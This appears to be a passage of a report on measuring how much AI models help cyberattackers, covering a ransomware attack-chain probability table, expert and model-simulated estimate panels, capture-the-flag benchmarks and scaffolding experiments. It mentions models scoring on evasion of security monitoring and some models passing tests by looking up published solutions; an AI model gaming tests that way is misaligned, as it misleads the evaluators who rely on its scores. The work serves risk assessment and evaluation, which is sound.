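The chance that an attack succeeds is the product of each step's probability of success, given that the earlier steps succeeded. In one scenario, a criminal group of about ten people uses ransomware against a company with 75 to 250 employees, encrypting its files until it pays and threatening to publish stolen data. The table starts with 1,000 attempts and applies the most likely value for each step's probability of success without help from AI. The last column gives the factor by which the number of paid ransoms would grow if that row's step always succeeded.

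| Step | Chance of success, given the earlier steps | Plausible range | Left of 1,000 attempts | Gain if certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain access | 60% | 25–90% | 600 | × 1.67 |
| Run malicious code | 50% | 20–90% | 300 | × 2.00 |
| Gain higher privileges | 70% | 25–90% | 210 | × 1.43 |
| Explore the network | 85% | 70–95% | 179 | × 1.18 |
| Spread to other machines | 65% | 50–80% | 116 | × 1.54 |
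| Collect data | 90% | 75–95% | 104 | × 1.11 |
| Keep control remotely | 90% | 80–100% | 94 | × 1.11 |
| Take the data out | 85% | 70–90% | 80 | × 1.18 |
| Encrypt the files | 80% | 60–90% | 64 | × 1.25 |
| Receive the ransom | 30% | 15–50% | 19 | × 3.33 |

About 6% of attempts succeed technically, and 2% result in a ransom payment. The researchers use a rougher figure of 10% for technical success to estimate how many attacks a group makes in a year.

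The last column is the risk achievement worth of each step, which for a chain is one divided by the step's probability. The victim's willingness to pay has the highest value, so it is the bottleneck, followed by running malicious code. Payment depends mostly on the target, for example on whether it has backups, insurance or a policy of refusing. Even if a model made every technical step certain to succeed, only 30% of attempts would earn a ransom.

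To keep the questions simple, the researchers asked experts to assume only that the previous step had succeeded, not all the earlier ones. This gives the same answer if no step can succeed until all the earlier ones have. But the researchers acknowledge that attackers may use tactics in a different order or more than once. In those cases, the shortcut can give the wrong answer.

Reconnaissance and tool preparation are missing from the table because the researchers set the probability of success for both at 100%. These are roughly the stages that the Google experts found most expensive. Both results can be right, since an attacker with enough time will nearly always finish preparing, but the time costs money. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a complete failure to prepare reduces the number of attempts, and the quality of the preparation affects the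 chances of success at later steps. Any benefit from cheaper preparation would therefore appear in those numbers. The 100% figures can't show it, although preparation may be where AI saves attackers the most.

### From benchmark scores to probabilities

The table describes attackers without useful AI. To estimate what AI adds, the researchers linked each step to a *benchmark*, a standard set of test tasks. They used Cybench and BountyBench, which consists of real vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people for reporting them. The experts imagined an AI that could solve a particular task and every easier one, then estimated the attacker's chance of succeeding at the step with its help.

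Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts invited to take part accepted. The study followed a modified *Delphi* procedure, in which experts give estimates separately, learn what the others think, and then revise their own. For each estimate, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. They gave a second set of estimates after an online discussion led by people with a strong forecasting record. A single scenario required 50 of these estimates from each expert in each round, so the human panel covered only the ransomware attack on a smaller company.

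For the other eight scenarios, the researchers replaced the human panel with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They assigned it five expert roles, such as malware analyst and network defence specialist, and asked for one round of estimates. A human expert then checked the estimates for implausible values. The earlier judgements about execution and lateral movement came from these simulated experts.

The researchers then put the estimates into a Bayesian network, with the benchmark scores at the top and the attack steps, numbers of attackers and damage below. They combine the estimates in a simulation that repeatedly picks one expert at random, draws a value for every quantity from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values. This produces a distribution of possible yearly damage.

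Real models do not solve tasks in order of difficulty, so the researchers converted each model's result into a number of tasks solved in order, starting from the easiest. The best BountyBench result they used came from an OpenAI system that solved the tasks they ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st. These ranks add up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and adding 15 would exceed 113, so they treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks. The experts' estimates therefore applied to a hypothetical AI that was more consistent than the real one on easy tasks and weaker on hard ones.

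### Where the panels expected AI to help

With the best AI of late 2025, estimated risk was higher than the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. An AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks would raise the estimates further. The numbers of attackers and attempts, the chance of success and the damage all contributed to the increase, and none was the main cause across the scenarios.

Many small improvements along a chain can add up. If five steps each become 10% more likely to succeed than before, the attack as a whole becomes 61% more likely to succeed (1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61), although no step has changed much. To divide the credit, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing out a joint result. In a chain, the share of a step is

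share of step i = ln(uᵢ / bᵢ) / Σ |ln(uⱼ / bⱼ)|

where b is the baseline probability and u the probability with AI. Suppose AI raises one step from 50% to 75% and another from 80% to 88%. The first improves by a factor of 1.5 and the second by 1.1, so the first gets 81% of the credit and the second 19%.

In their summary, the researchers list three tactics with the most uplift: execution, impact (which includes encrypting files and demanding payment) and initial access. Their detailed results add lateral movement and privilege escalation. The pattern varied widely between scenarios, and initial access sometimes had a negative share, meaning the estimated chance of success was lower with AI than without.

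The list may partly reflect which questions the panels received. To save time, the researchers did not ask for new estimates where the baseline was already 85% or more. In the ransomware scenario, this left exactly the five tactics on the list. A step that starts at 90% cannot improve by more than a factor of 1.11, so leaving it out has little effect on the total. However, its absence from the list does not show that AI fails to help with it.

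The step that AI helps most may not be the one that limits the attack. In the ransomware scenario, payment is the limiting step, and the simulated experts thought technical ability would hardly affect it. The human panel disagreed more about the probability of payment than about almost any other. Some argued that AI could find more damaging data or write more persuasive messages, while others thought company policy and professional negotiators would matter more.

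The panels also disagreed about what limits the number of attackers, a constraint that a ranking of attack stages would miss. The simulated experts were divided over whether the main limit was technical expertise or organisation and money. Some of the human experts thought the hardest part of joining the ransomware business was gaining the trust of other criminals, which a better model would not provide. Others expected new groups to manage without that trust.

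### How much weight the estimates can bear

The plausible ranges in the ransomware table are too wide to rank the technical steps by how much they limit the attack. With the most likely values, running malicious code is a tighter limit than gaining access. But if the true values were 90% for running code and 25% for gaining access, both within the ranges, making access certain would quadruple the number of paid ransoms, and access would be the tightest limit, ahead of payment.

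Experts also differ in how well they judge their own uncertainty. They should arguably give wider ranges when their estimates are far from the group's average. The correlation between distance from the average and width of the range was 0.38 on average, but varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. One expert's estimate with AI was only a third of the baseline, and another gave the same estimate whether the AI could solve easy tasks or hard ones.

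The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, and never more than 15% away. Some agreement was expected, because both groups started from the same baseline and a probability cannot exceed 100%. For quantities without a ceiling, such as the number of attackers, the simulated estimates were up to 70% lower. The estimated increase in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. In the espionage scenario, the estimated risk fell when attackers used the AI of late 2025. The simulated experts expected some friction from using AI tools, but they also gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which lowered the average for reasons unrelated to AI.

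Even if experts agreed perfectly, their estimates could still be wrong. There are no data linking benchmark scores to success at a step in real attacks, and Jackson and colleagues list how hard it is to get well-calibrated estimates from experts among the main obstacles to using Bayesian networks for AI risk. Controlled studies of attackers with and without AI would be better evidence, but they are expensive, and nobody can run a realistic one on state espionage. They also cannot measure systems that do not exist yet, so forecasts will still depend on judgement.

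Experts' estimates are more reliable when they concern work the experts do themselves, such as the number of days a task takes. Experts can also identify limits that a better model would not remove, such as a backup that is not connected to the network. Because they give numbers and reasons for each step, others can see exactly where they disagree. But only trials of the whole chain can test whether the product of their estimates matches how often whole attacks succeed. The researchers advise against using their exact figures for decisions.

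### Raising one aspect at a time

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) uses "bottleneck" for an aspect of an AI system, such as a capability, an area of knowledge or an affordance, rather than for an attack stage. Affordances are the inputs, configurations and surroundings that let the system act. The assessor imagines one aspect at the highest level plausible for that system, holds everything else constant, and asks what new kinds of harm become possible and at what level they first appear.

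This procedure comes closer to searching for the limiting layer than the other two studies do. Capabilities and knowledge belong mostly to the model, while affordances include its tools and access, so an assessor has to consider them separately. Holding the rest constant also matches the definition of a binding constraint. But the procedure produces scenarios to investigate and doesn't measure how much the chance of success changes. The maximum plausible level may also be a small step for one aspect and a very large one for another, which makes results hard to compare across aspects.

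Changing one aspect at a time can also miss the effect of changing several together. Suppose an attack has two independent requirements, each with a 10% chance of being met. The attack succeeds 1% of the time. Making one requirement certain raises this to 10%, while making both certain raises it to 100%. Wisakanto and colleagues therefore add a separate step in which assessors consider how aspects might strengthen one another.

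### Stage rankings and cut sets

In a fault tree, a chain of necessary steps is a single AND gate, like the three barriers. The steps can't be ranked from the gate's logic alone, so the ranking comes entirely from the experts' numerical estimates.

The chain is simple because those probabilities already include most of the alternative routes. Suppose an attacker can gain access by either of two independent routes, one with a 50% chance of success and the other with 20%. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6, the same 60% as in the ransomware table. Closing the first route would reduce it to 20%, while closing the second would reduce it only to 50%. A defender who has only the 60% figure cannot tell which closure would help more. A cut set analysis would list the two routes separately, but experts would then have to estimate each one, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of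 Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* was designed to avoid that work. Its method allows for alternatives within a tactic, but the researchers used them sparingly.

The experts' estimates also combine the layers of the attack pipeline. An expert who estimates a step "with an AI that can solve this task" has to assume some scaffolding, budget and operator skill, and two experts may assume different things. The researchers assume attackers have full access to the AI's abilities, although they suggest a later version could include the chance of getting past its safeguards. The experts often name a layer in their written reasons, such as the victim's network or the group's organisation, but the probabilities used in the calculation are not broken down by layer. To separate the layers, the researchers would have to ask the experts to estimate each step again, first with the same model and a better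 scaffold, then with the same scaffold and a better model.

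## What tests of models on isolated tasks can show

Testing a model on isolated tasks can replace some of the experts' guesses with measurements. The results are good evidence about individual skills, but by themselves they do not show which skill or layer limits an attack.

### How a capture-the-flag test works

Many isolated tests of cyber skills are capture-the-flag challenges, like the 50 that Google DeepMind used. The evaluator builds a practice system with a weakness and hides a short piece of text, the flag, where a player can reach it only by exploiting that weakness. The model writes a command, the scaffolding runs it and returns the output, and the model uses the output to decide what to do next. This repeats until the model submits the flag or reaches a limit on tokens, steps, time or money. A program can check the flag, so nobody has to judge the quality of the attempt.

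The same model may pass on one attempt and fail on the next, so evaluators repeat each task. They report either the average success rate of a single attempt or *pass@k*, the share of tasks that the model solved at least once in k attempts. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes pass rates as the main statistics from its tests of unreleased models, according to its *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*.

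The two figures can differ widely. A model with a 20% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt has a 93% chance of solving it at least once in twelve attempts. The 93% figure is relevant to an attacker who can keep trying unnoticed, and the 20% figure to one who has only one chance.

### AISI's narrow suite and time horizons

AISI has a suite of 96 narrow cyber tasks in areas such as reverse engineering, web exploitation and cryptography. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used 70 of them so that new models could be compared with old ones. Of the 70, 18 suit people with a technical background but little security knowledge, 25 suit apprentices, 19 suit practitioners with three to ten years' experience, and 8 suit experts with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

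AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that the best models could manage apprentice-level tasks in 2023 and began to complete expert-level ones in 2025. In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded on 73% of attempts at expert-level tasks, with a higher limit of 50 million tokens.

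To follow progress over time, AISI converts success rates into a *time horizon*. This is the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability, where length means the time a human expert would need. AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. The analyst fits an S-shaped curve to the results, usually of the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b·ln t))

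Here t is the expert's time, a is higher for more capable models, and b determines how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. Setting the probability to 80% gives the horizon:

t₈₀ = e^((a − ln 4)/b)

If b is 1, the horizon at 50% reliability is four times as long as the horizon at 80%, so horizons are comparable only at the same reliability. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates Claude Sonnet 4.5's 80% horizon at 16 minutes on tasks similar to those in the suite, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens.

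In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, which raises the implied yearly growth from just under threefold to nearly sixfold. With any one model left out, the later estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The rate depends on the token limit, and AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports a steeper trend with a higher limit.

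Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded the trend. AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of faster growth, or measure precisely how far above the trend they were. The suite had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest took twelve hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five every time.

### Skills that improve at different speeds

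A single horizon combines many skills, which may not improve together. The research organisation Epoch AI looked separately at finding a flaw in software and at developing an exploit, which is a way of using the flaw to make the software do something it should not. Its *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which measure exploit development, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

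The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. The best models had nearly mastered every benchmark Epoch AI knew of for finding flaws in source code, so Epoch AI instead counted the serious flaws that 21 notable organisations recorded. The count was 142% above the 2025 average in April 2026 and 262% above it in May, after Anthropic had given companies Mythos Preview to secure their software. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in free usage, and this budget, rather than the model, may account for much of the increase.

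Some evidence also suggests that earlier models were already good at finding flaws. In curl, a heavily audited code library whose maintainers had already used several AI scanners, Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage in finding flaws probably lay more in producing fewer false alarms and judging severity better.

If an attack needs both a new flaw and an exploit for it, this pattern suggests that exploit development had been the tighter limit. But an attacker who uses a published flaw that the target has not yet fixed does not need to find a new one, so progress in finding flaws would not affect that attack.

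Later models have also improved unevenly. The security company Irregular tested two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and the newer GPT-6 Astra, on single tasks in three areas and on long scenarios with many steps. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these average success rates:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
| Vulnerability research and exploitation | 85% | 100% |
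| Evasion of security and monitoring tools | 51% | 52% |
| Long scenarios | 27% | 59% |

Success on the long scenarios more than doubled while evasion hardly changed, so better evasion is unlikely to be the reason. The gains on the other single tasks might explain the increase. If the chance of success rises from 85% to 100% on each of five independent steps, the chance of completing all five rises by a factor of 2.25, about as much as the long-scenario score did. But better planning over long runs could produce the same results, and we can't tell from the scores which explanation is right.

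### What isolated tests do well

Isolated tests are cheap enough to repeat. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a run with up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and at most $60. At that average, five attempts at all 96 tasks in the suite would cost about $4,800. Token limits keep the cost down and make results comparable across models.

Such comparisons can help defenders estimate how long they have before a skill becomes available in a model whose developer can no longer monitor or withdraw it. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, performed about as well on AISI's narrow tasks as the best closed models released four months earlier. For open models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

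Isolated tasks also prevent one weakness from hiding another. A model that fails at the second step of a long chain never reaches the eighth, so the evaluator learns nothing about its ability there unless a separate test starts at that step. Isolated tests are therefore the most direct way to estimate the probability of a single basic event, provided the task is representative of what the attacker would face.

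### Which skills an attack needs

A low score on an isolated task matters only if the attack depends on the skill being tested. AISI and its American counterpart CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning a known flaw into a working exploit. The highest level is running code of the model's choice. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, Kimi K3 did not reach that level on any of the 41 tasks. The strongest models in the comparison reached it on an average of 20.

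Kimi K3 nevertheless completed a simulated attack on a company network that had a planted attack route and no defenders. The route evidently did not require exploit development, the skill Kimi K3 lacked, so that skill was not in every minimal cut set of the fault tree. An evaluator who had seen only the result of zero out of 41 might have wrongly named exploit development as the limit on this attack.

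### How errors accumulate

Even if the tests cover the right skills, a model can score high on each step and still have a low success rate on the whole chain. If each of ten independent steps succeeds 80% of the time, the chain succeeds 11% of the time. At 90% per step, the chain succeeds 35% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 90% of the time. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the model solved all 22 single tasks at least once but averaged 28% on eleven long scenarios. Irregular also found that the model's performance declined when a task required sustained, coherent reasoning or quick decisions.

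Multiplying the scores from isolated tasks can give too high or too low an estimate of the agent's chance of completing the whole chain. It can be too high because an isolated task usually begins from a clean state and has a stated goal, whereas in a chain the agent must work out what to do next with whatever the earlier steps produced. The estimate can also be too low, since the agent may be able to retry a step or find another way round it.

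Retrying achieves little if the model fails the same tasks every time. Checking for this requires the results for each task, not just an average score. GPT-6 Astra failed every attempt at two of Irregular's single tasks, and both must have been evasion tasks, because its success rate in the other two areas was 100%.

### Whether a low score reflects the model or its setup

A low score may be due to the scaffold or the token limit rather than the model. AISI acknowledges that its simple scaffold and its limit of 2.5 million tokens lower the scores. For example, GPT-5.5 failed to reliably solve only one long task, and it solved that task on every attempt once AISI removed the limit. For one of its test sets, Irregular tries several scaffolds and reports the best result. This reduces the problem, but a low score could still mean that nobody has found a suitable scaffold yet.

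Software faults can also cause failures unrelated to the model. Other problems inflate the score. CAISI found that some models had passed capture-the-flag challenges by looking up published solutions online. Evaluators also often switch off a model's safeguards to measure its full ability, as CAISI did with the American models it compared with Kimi K3. The score then applies to a version of the model that the public cannot use. An attacker who has to work with the safeguards on must meet an additional requirement that the test does not measure.

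### When a test is too easy

A test is *saturated* when the best models score close to the highest achievable score. That score may be well below 100%, because some tasks have faulty descriptions or no solution. ExploitGym tests models on 898 software flaws and estimates that only 60% to 70% of them allow the outcome that counts as success. Epoch AI therefore treated 65% as a perfect score, so a raw score of 60% would count as 92%.

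A benchmark can hide real differences between models that all score near its maximum. According to Epoch AI, some people considered Mythos Preview no better than GPT-5.5, partly because both scored near the maximum on the benchmarks then in use and partly because some of the tests had used an early version of Mythos Preview. Newer, harder benchmarks revealed a large gap in exploit development.

A saturated test also cannot rank the stages of an attack. If a model scores nearly 100% on three skills, the scores do not show which will fail first against a harder target. A perfect score on a small test does not prove near-perfect reliability either. If a model passes all 30 of its attempts, five at each of six tasks, its true success rate could be as low as about 90% at the 95% confidence level, assuming the attempts are independent and equally difficult. A chain of ten such steps would succeed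 only 35% of the time.

If a test of one skill is large enough and its tasks are as hard as the real ones, a perfect score rules out that skill as the binding constraint. The limit must then be another skill, another layer or the way the agent combines its skills, but the score does not show which.

METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, expects many benchmarks designed around human abilities to become less useful as models become very good. Evaluators have responded with harder tests. On Irregular's FrontierCyber, where models work on real software and hardware without planted flaws, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 of 226 challenges and GPT-6 Astra solved 86. Neither solved any in the hardest group. AISI has built harder simulated networks, but its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved the hardest of them in every completed run.

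### What cut sets add to the scores

A cut set analysis would add the logic for combining the scores. Suppose an outcome required one success in each of Irregular's three areas, the successes were independent, and each average score equalled the probability of success in that area. GPT-5.6 Sol would then succeed 0.94 × 0.85 × 0.51 = 41% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 52% of the time. Evasion would limit both models the most, and perfect evasion would nearly double either model's success rate.

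If the target instead has no monitoring, evasion is unnecessary and drops out of the cut set. GPT-5.6 Sol would then succeed 80% of the time, limited by vulnerability research and exploitation, and GPT-6 Astra would always succeed. The limiting skill changes with the target even though the models' scores stay the same.

The analysis would also identify basic events that nobody has tested. In the previous section's ransomware scenario, the tightest limit was whether the victim pays, which capture-the-flag challenges cannot measure.

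But without probabilities, the three skills would tie, just as the three barriers did. The analyst therefore needs tests like Irregular's, even though their scores are not quite the probabilities the analysis calls for. A success rate depends on how difficult the evaluator made the tasks, so 52% in evasion and 100% in exploitation do not prove that evasion is the harder part of a real attack. Evaluators also cannot always judge difficulty beforehand. On FrontierCyber, GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the challenges that Irregular had predicted would be hard, but only 30% of those in the medium group.

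A fault tree needs the probability of each event for a particular attacker and target, given that the earlier steps have succeeded. To estimate these probabilities, evaluators would have to match each task's difficulty to that target and start the model from the state the earlier steps actually produce. They would also have to use the same scaffolding and budget throughout.

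## Experiments that change one layer of the pipeline

An evaluator can look for the binding constraint directly by changing only one layer and measuring how much the whole system improves. This shows the effect of an actual improvement, whereas Birnbaum's measure gives the effect per unit of probability. Researchers have changed the scaffolding and the compute budget in this way. The RAND Corporation compared how an AI agent and people using chatbots did on the same cybersecurity challenges, but several layers changed between its two studies.

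### Changing the scaffolding

Some of the clearest results come from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of two-dimensional puzzle games unrelated to attacks. The games have no instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal by trial and error. The score compares the number of actions a model needs with a human baseline, so a score of 60% does not mean the model solved 60% of the games.

In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games in the benchmark's official harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that this harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. The model's context included its recent moves but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. OpenAI then turned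 on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the reasoning, and the other summarises a long conversation instead of cutting off the beginning. The score rose to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens.

The model and the games were the same, so the improvement came from the scaffolding. Because OpenAI gives a score only for the two settings together, their separate contributions are unknown. OpenAI also trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, so part of the gain may come from how well this harness suits this model. A model with different training might gain less.

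ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, later varied both the harness and the reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the model's scores at six effort levels in two harnesses. The standard harness is minimal and the same for every developer's models, and the model has to decide which notes to carry forward. The "provider adapter" keeps the model's reasoning and summarises long conversations, much as OpenAI's version did.

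| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |

Switching from the standard harness to the adapter at low effort adds 80.5 points, while raising effort from low to maximum with the standard harness adds 45.2. Scaffolding is therefore the tighter limit. Higher spending does not explain the adapter's larger gain, because the best run with the adapter cost about $19,000 and the best run without it cost about $26,000.

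With the adapter, raising the effort from low to maximum adds only 0.6 points. Extra reasoning may partly substitute for memory, since a model that has forgotten why it made a move can work it out again with enough thought. But scores near 100% also leave little room for improvement. Maximum effort closes 55% of the gap to 100% in the standard harness and 30% with the adapter, a much smaller contrast than the difference in points gained. The adapter scores also go up and down as effort increases, so the 0.6-point gain may be chance.

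In the standard harness, low reasoning effort scored half as much as no reasoning. If that result is not due to chance, a small increase in one layer (reasoning) made the whole system perform worse, which a standard fault tree cannot represent.

Newer models have not closed the gap between the harnesses. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a provider adapter and 70.3% in the standard harness, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with an adapter and 49.8% without. Upgrading from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra raised Astra's best score in the standard harness by 7.6 points, while adding the adapter to GPT-6.2 Astra raised its score by 29.7 points. The ranking of the models also depends on the harness, since Claude Fable 5.2 scored highest in the standard one, at 81.2%.

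ARC Prize deliberately keeps its standard harness bare, so an attacker who already uses a good commercial harness would probably not gain this much by switching to another. The gain also depends on how much a task relies on memory. Long attacks require an agent to keep track of earlier results, but we can't infer from puzzle scores how much a better harness would help a particular attack.

### Changing the compute budget

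When AISI removed the limit of 2.5 million tokens per task from its narrow suite, success rates rose so high that AISI could no longer calculate time horizons. The token budget, which AISI had set itself, had therefore been limiting success in those tests.

The token limit did not constrain every model, however. GPT-5.5 needed more tokens to solve one long task reliably, but Claude Mythos Preview did not.

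AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens, forty times as many, in its simulated attacks on whole networks. It found that performance would probably keep improving beyond that limit, and that recent models benefited disproportionately from raising it.

A simplified calculation illustrates how a better model can get more out of the same budget. Suppose the larger budget pays for forty independent attempts instead of one:

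| Chance of success per attempt | Chance of at least one success in forty | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.9% | 3.8 |
| 2% | 55% | 53 |
| 20% | almost 100% | 80 |
| 90% | almost 100% | 10 |

A large token budget helps most for models of intermediate ability, because the weakest model hardly ever succeeds and the strongest rarely needs another attempt. These figures are only illustrative, since a real agent spends its tokens on one long run rather than forty separate ones and may repeat the same mistake. But they show why an evaluator who measures the value of extra tokens for one model cannot assume it will be the same for the next.

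AISI also tested a later version of Mythos Preview, which had the same product name but did better than the earlier one. An experiment that changes the budget while holding the model fixed therefore has to use the same version throughout.

### RAND's two studies

RAND first measured how much AI helped people with capture-the-flag challenges. Participants ranged from novices to technically skilled users, some with a background in cybersecurity. They had up to eight hours and could use the best chatbots of August 2025. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) report in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that participants generally struggled and almost never solved the harder challenges, even with AI. The uplift from AI was not statistically significant.

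There may be some uplift even when the result is not statistically significant. If a challenge is so hard that almost everyone fails even with help, it cannot reveal a modest improvement, just as a saturated test cannot distinguish two very strong models.

The researchers then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. It solved every challenge in under an hour, and model usage cost less than $20 in total. The instructions contained no meaningful cybersecurity knowledge, and the human overseers mainly dealt with processes that had stopped responding.

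At least three layers changed between the two studies:

| | People with chatbots | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Best models of August 2025 | Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6 |
| Scaffolding | Chatbot that gives advice | Agent that runs commands itself |
| Operator | Participant who does the work | Researcher who gives simple instructions and steps in occasionally |
| Time | Up to eight hours | Under an hour per challenge |

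The comparison therefore cannot show which change mattered most. The newer models may have been good enough in an ordinary chat window. The 2025 models may already have had enough knowledge but lacked software that let them run a command, read the error and try again. Or the people may have been the limit, because they misunderstood good advice, carried it out wrongly or gave up too soon.

Each of the three layers has an old and a new version, which makes eight combinations. Two are impossible because a chatbot that only gives advice needs a person to carry it out. RAND's studies cover two of the remaining six. To separate the layers, researchers would also have to test the 2025 models in an agent harness, the newer models in a chat window, and both sets of models as agents that a person directs closely.

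Even so, if an agent in the second study solved a challenge with instructions that contained no cybersecurity knowledge, the fault tree for that challenge has at least one cut set that does not include an expert operator. One success is enough to prove this, whichever layer made it possible. Sperisen and colleagues go further and say that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve these challenges. That is plausible, but the researchers ran the agent themselves and did not repeat the study with novices.

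The conclusion applies only to targets that no one is actively defending. Sperisen and colleagues think such challenges are close to saturation, and recommend tests with active defenders, who can also use AI. Those tests will cost more, and their results will depend on the defenders' skill.

The researchers also noticed that one model used another model's progress on the same target, which saved it time and money. In an experiment on layers, this would credit the later configuration with the earlier one's work, so the target has to be reset before each run.

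### When the effect of one layer depends on another

To see how much the missing combinations matter, suppose people with an old chatbot solve 5% of a set of challenges, and a new model in an agent harness solves 95%. With these invented figures, and leaving the operator aside, four very different explanations fit the same two results:

| Explanation | New model in a chat window | Old model in an agent harness |
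|---|---|---|
| Only the model matters | 95% | 5% |
| Only the harness matters | 5% | 95% |
| Both improvements are necessary | 5% | 5% |
| Either improvement is enough | 95% | 95% |

If both improvements are necessary, as under an AND gate, an evaluator who tests each upgrade separately on the old system will find that neither has any effect. An evaluator who downgrades each layer of the new system separately will find that both layers are indispensable. If either improvement is enough, as under an OR gate, each upgrade alone will seem to produce the whole gain, and each downgrade alone will seem harmless.

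The right starting point therefore depends on the question. Someone who wants to know what an attacker with today's tools would gain from a better model should start with those tools. A defender who wants to know whether removing one layer would stop the attack should start with the complete system.

Shapley values, which SaferAI used to divide credit among attack steps, do not solve this problem. They average a layer's contribution over every order in which the layers could improve. The model and the harness each get half of the credit in both the AND case and the OR case, even though removing one layer stops the attack only in the AND case.

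In real systems, layers usually interact only partly, and whether they appear to reinforce or replace each other can depend on the arithmetic. *The Next Web's OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* attributes GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% to the harness. But when GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar harness, it scored only 38.3%:

| | Standard harness | With retained reasoning and summaries |
|---|---|---|
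| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The better harness raised the newer model's score by 37 points and the older model's by 25, but it multiplied the newer model's score by 1.6 and the older model's by 2.9. The point gains suggest that model and harness reinforce each other, while the ratios suggest that each partly makes up for weaknesses in the other. The comparison is rough because the two models played different sets of games.

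Both calculations are correct. If an attack has two independent requirements under an AND gate, improving one multiplies the chance of success by the same factor however likely the other is. The gain in percentage points is larger when the other is already likely, even though the two are independent. Ratios are therefore a better test of whether necessary steps interact, as long as the results stay well below 100%. GPT-6 Astra could not have matched the older model's factor of 2.9, because that would have required a score of about 180%.

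It can also be impossible to change one layer without affecting another. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra in a third harness that let it write and run its own code. The model built maze solvers, planners and small software libraries for particular games. A better model in such a harness would probably also build better tools. ARC Prize therefore treats these results as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

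Layers can also compete for the same resources. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes an agent system for a contest with strict limits on hardware and time. To run a model with 176 billion parameters alongside several agent sessions, Frieder had to compress it by removing some of its components and storing the rest at lower precision. A larger model leaves less memory for parallel agents, so researchers working under such limits can't improve one layer and hold the rest fixed. The system scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3 with a model that anyone can download. Frieder attributes this score to many complementary choices rather than to any single component. An attack pipeline may likewise have several layers of similar importance and none that clearly limits the rest.

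Detecting all interactions requires testing every combination of layer versions. Five layers with two versions each give 32 configurations, and each configuration needs many runs. Detecting an interaction between two layers takes about four times as many runs in total as detecting an equally large difference between two configurations, because the estimate combines four uncertain success rates instead of two. A new model may then change the answer, as one did for the token budget.

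### Finding the cause in the log of a failed run

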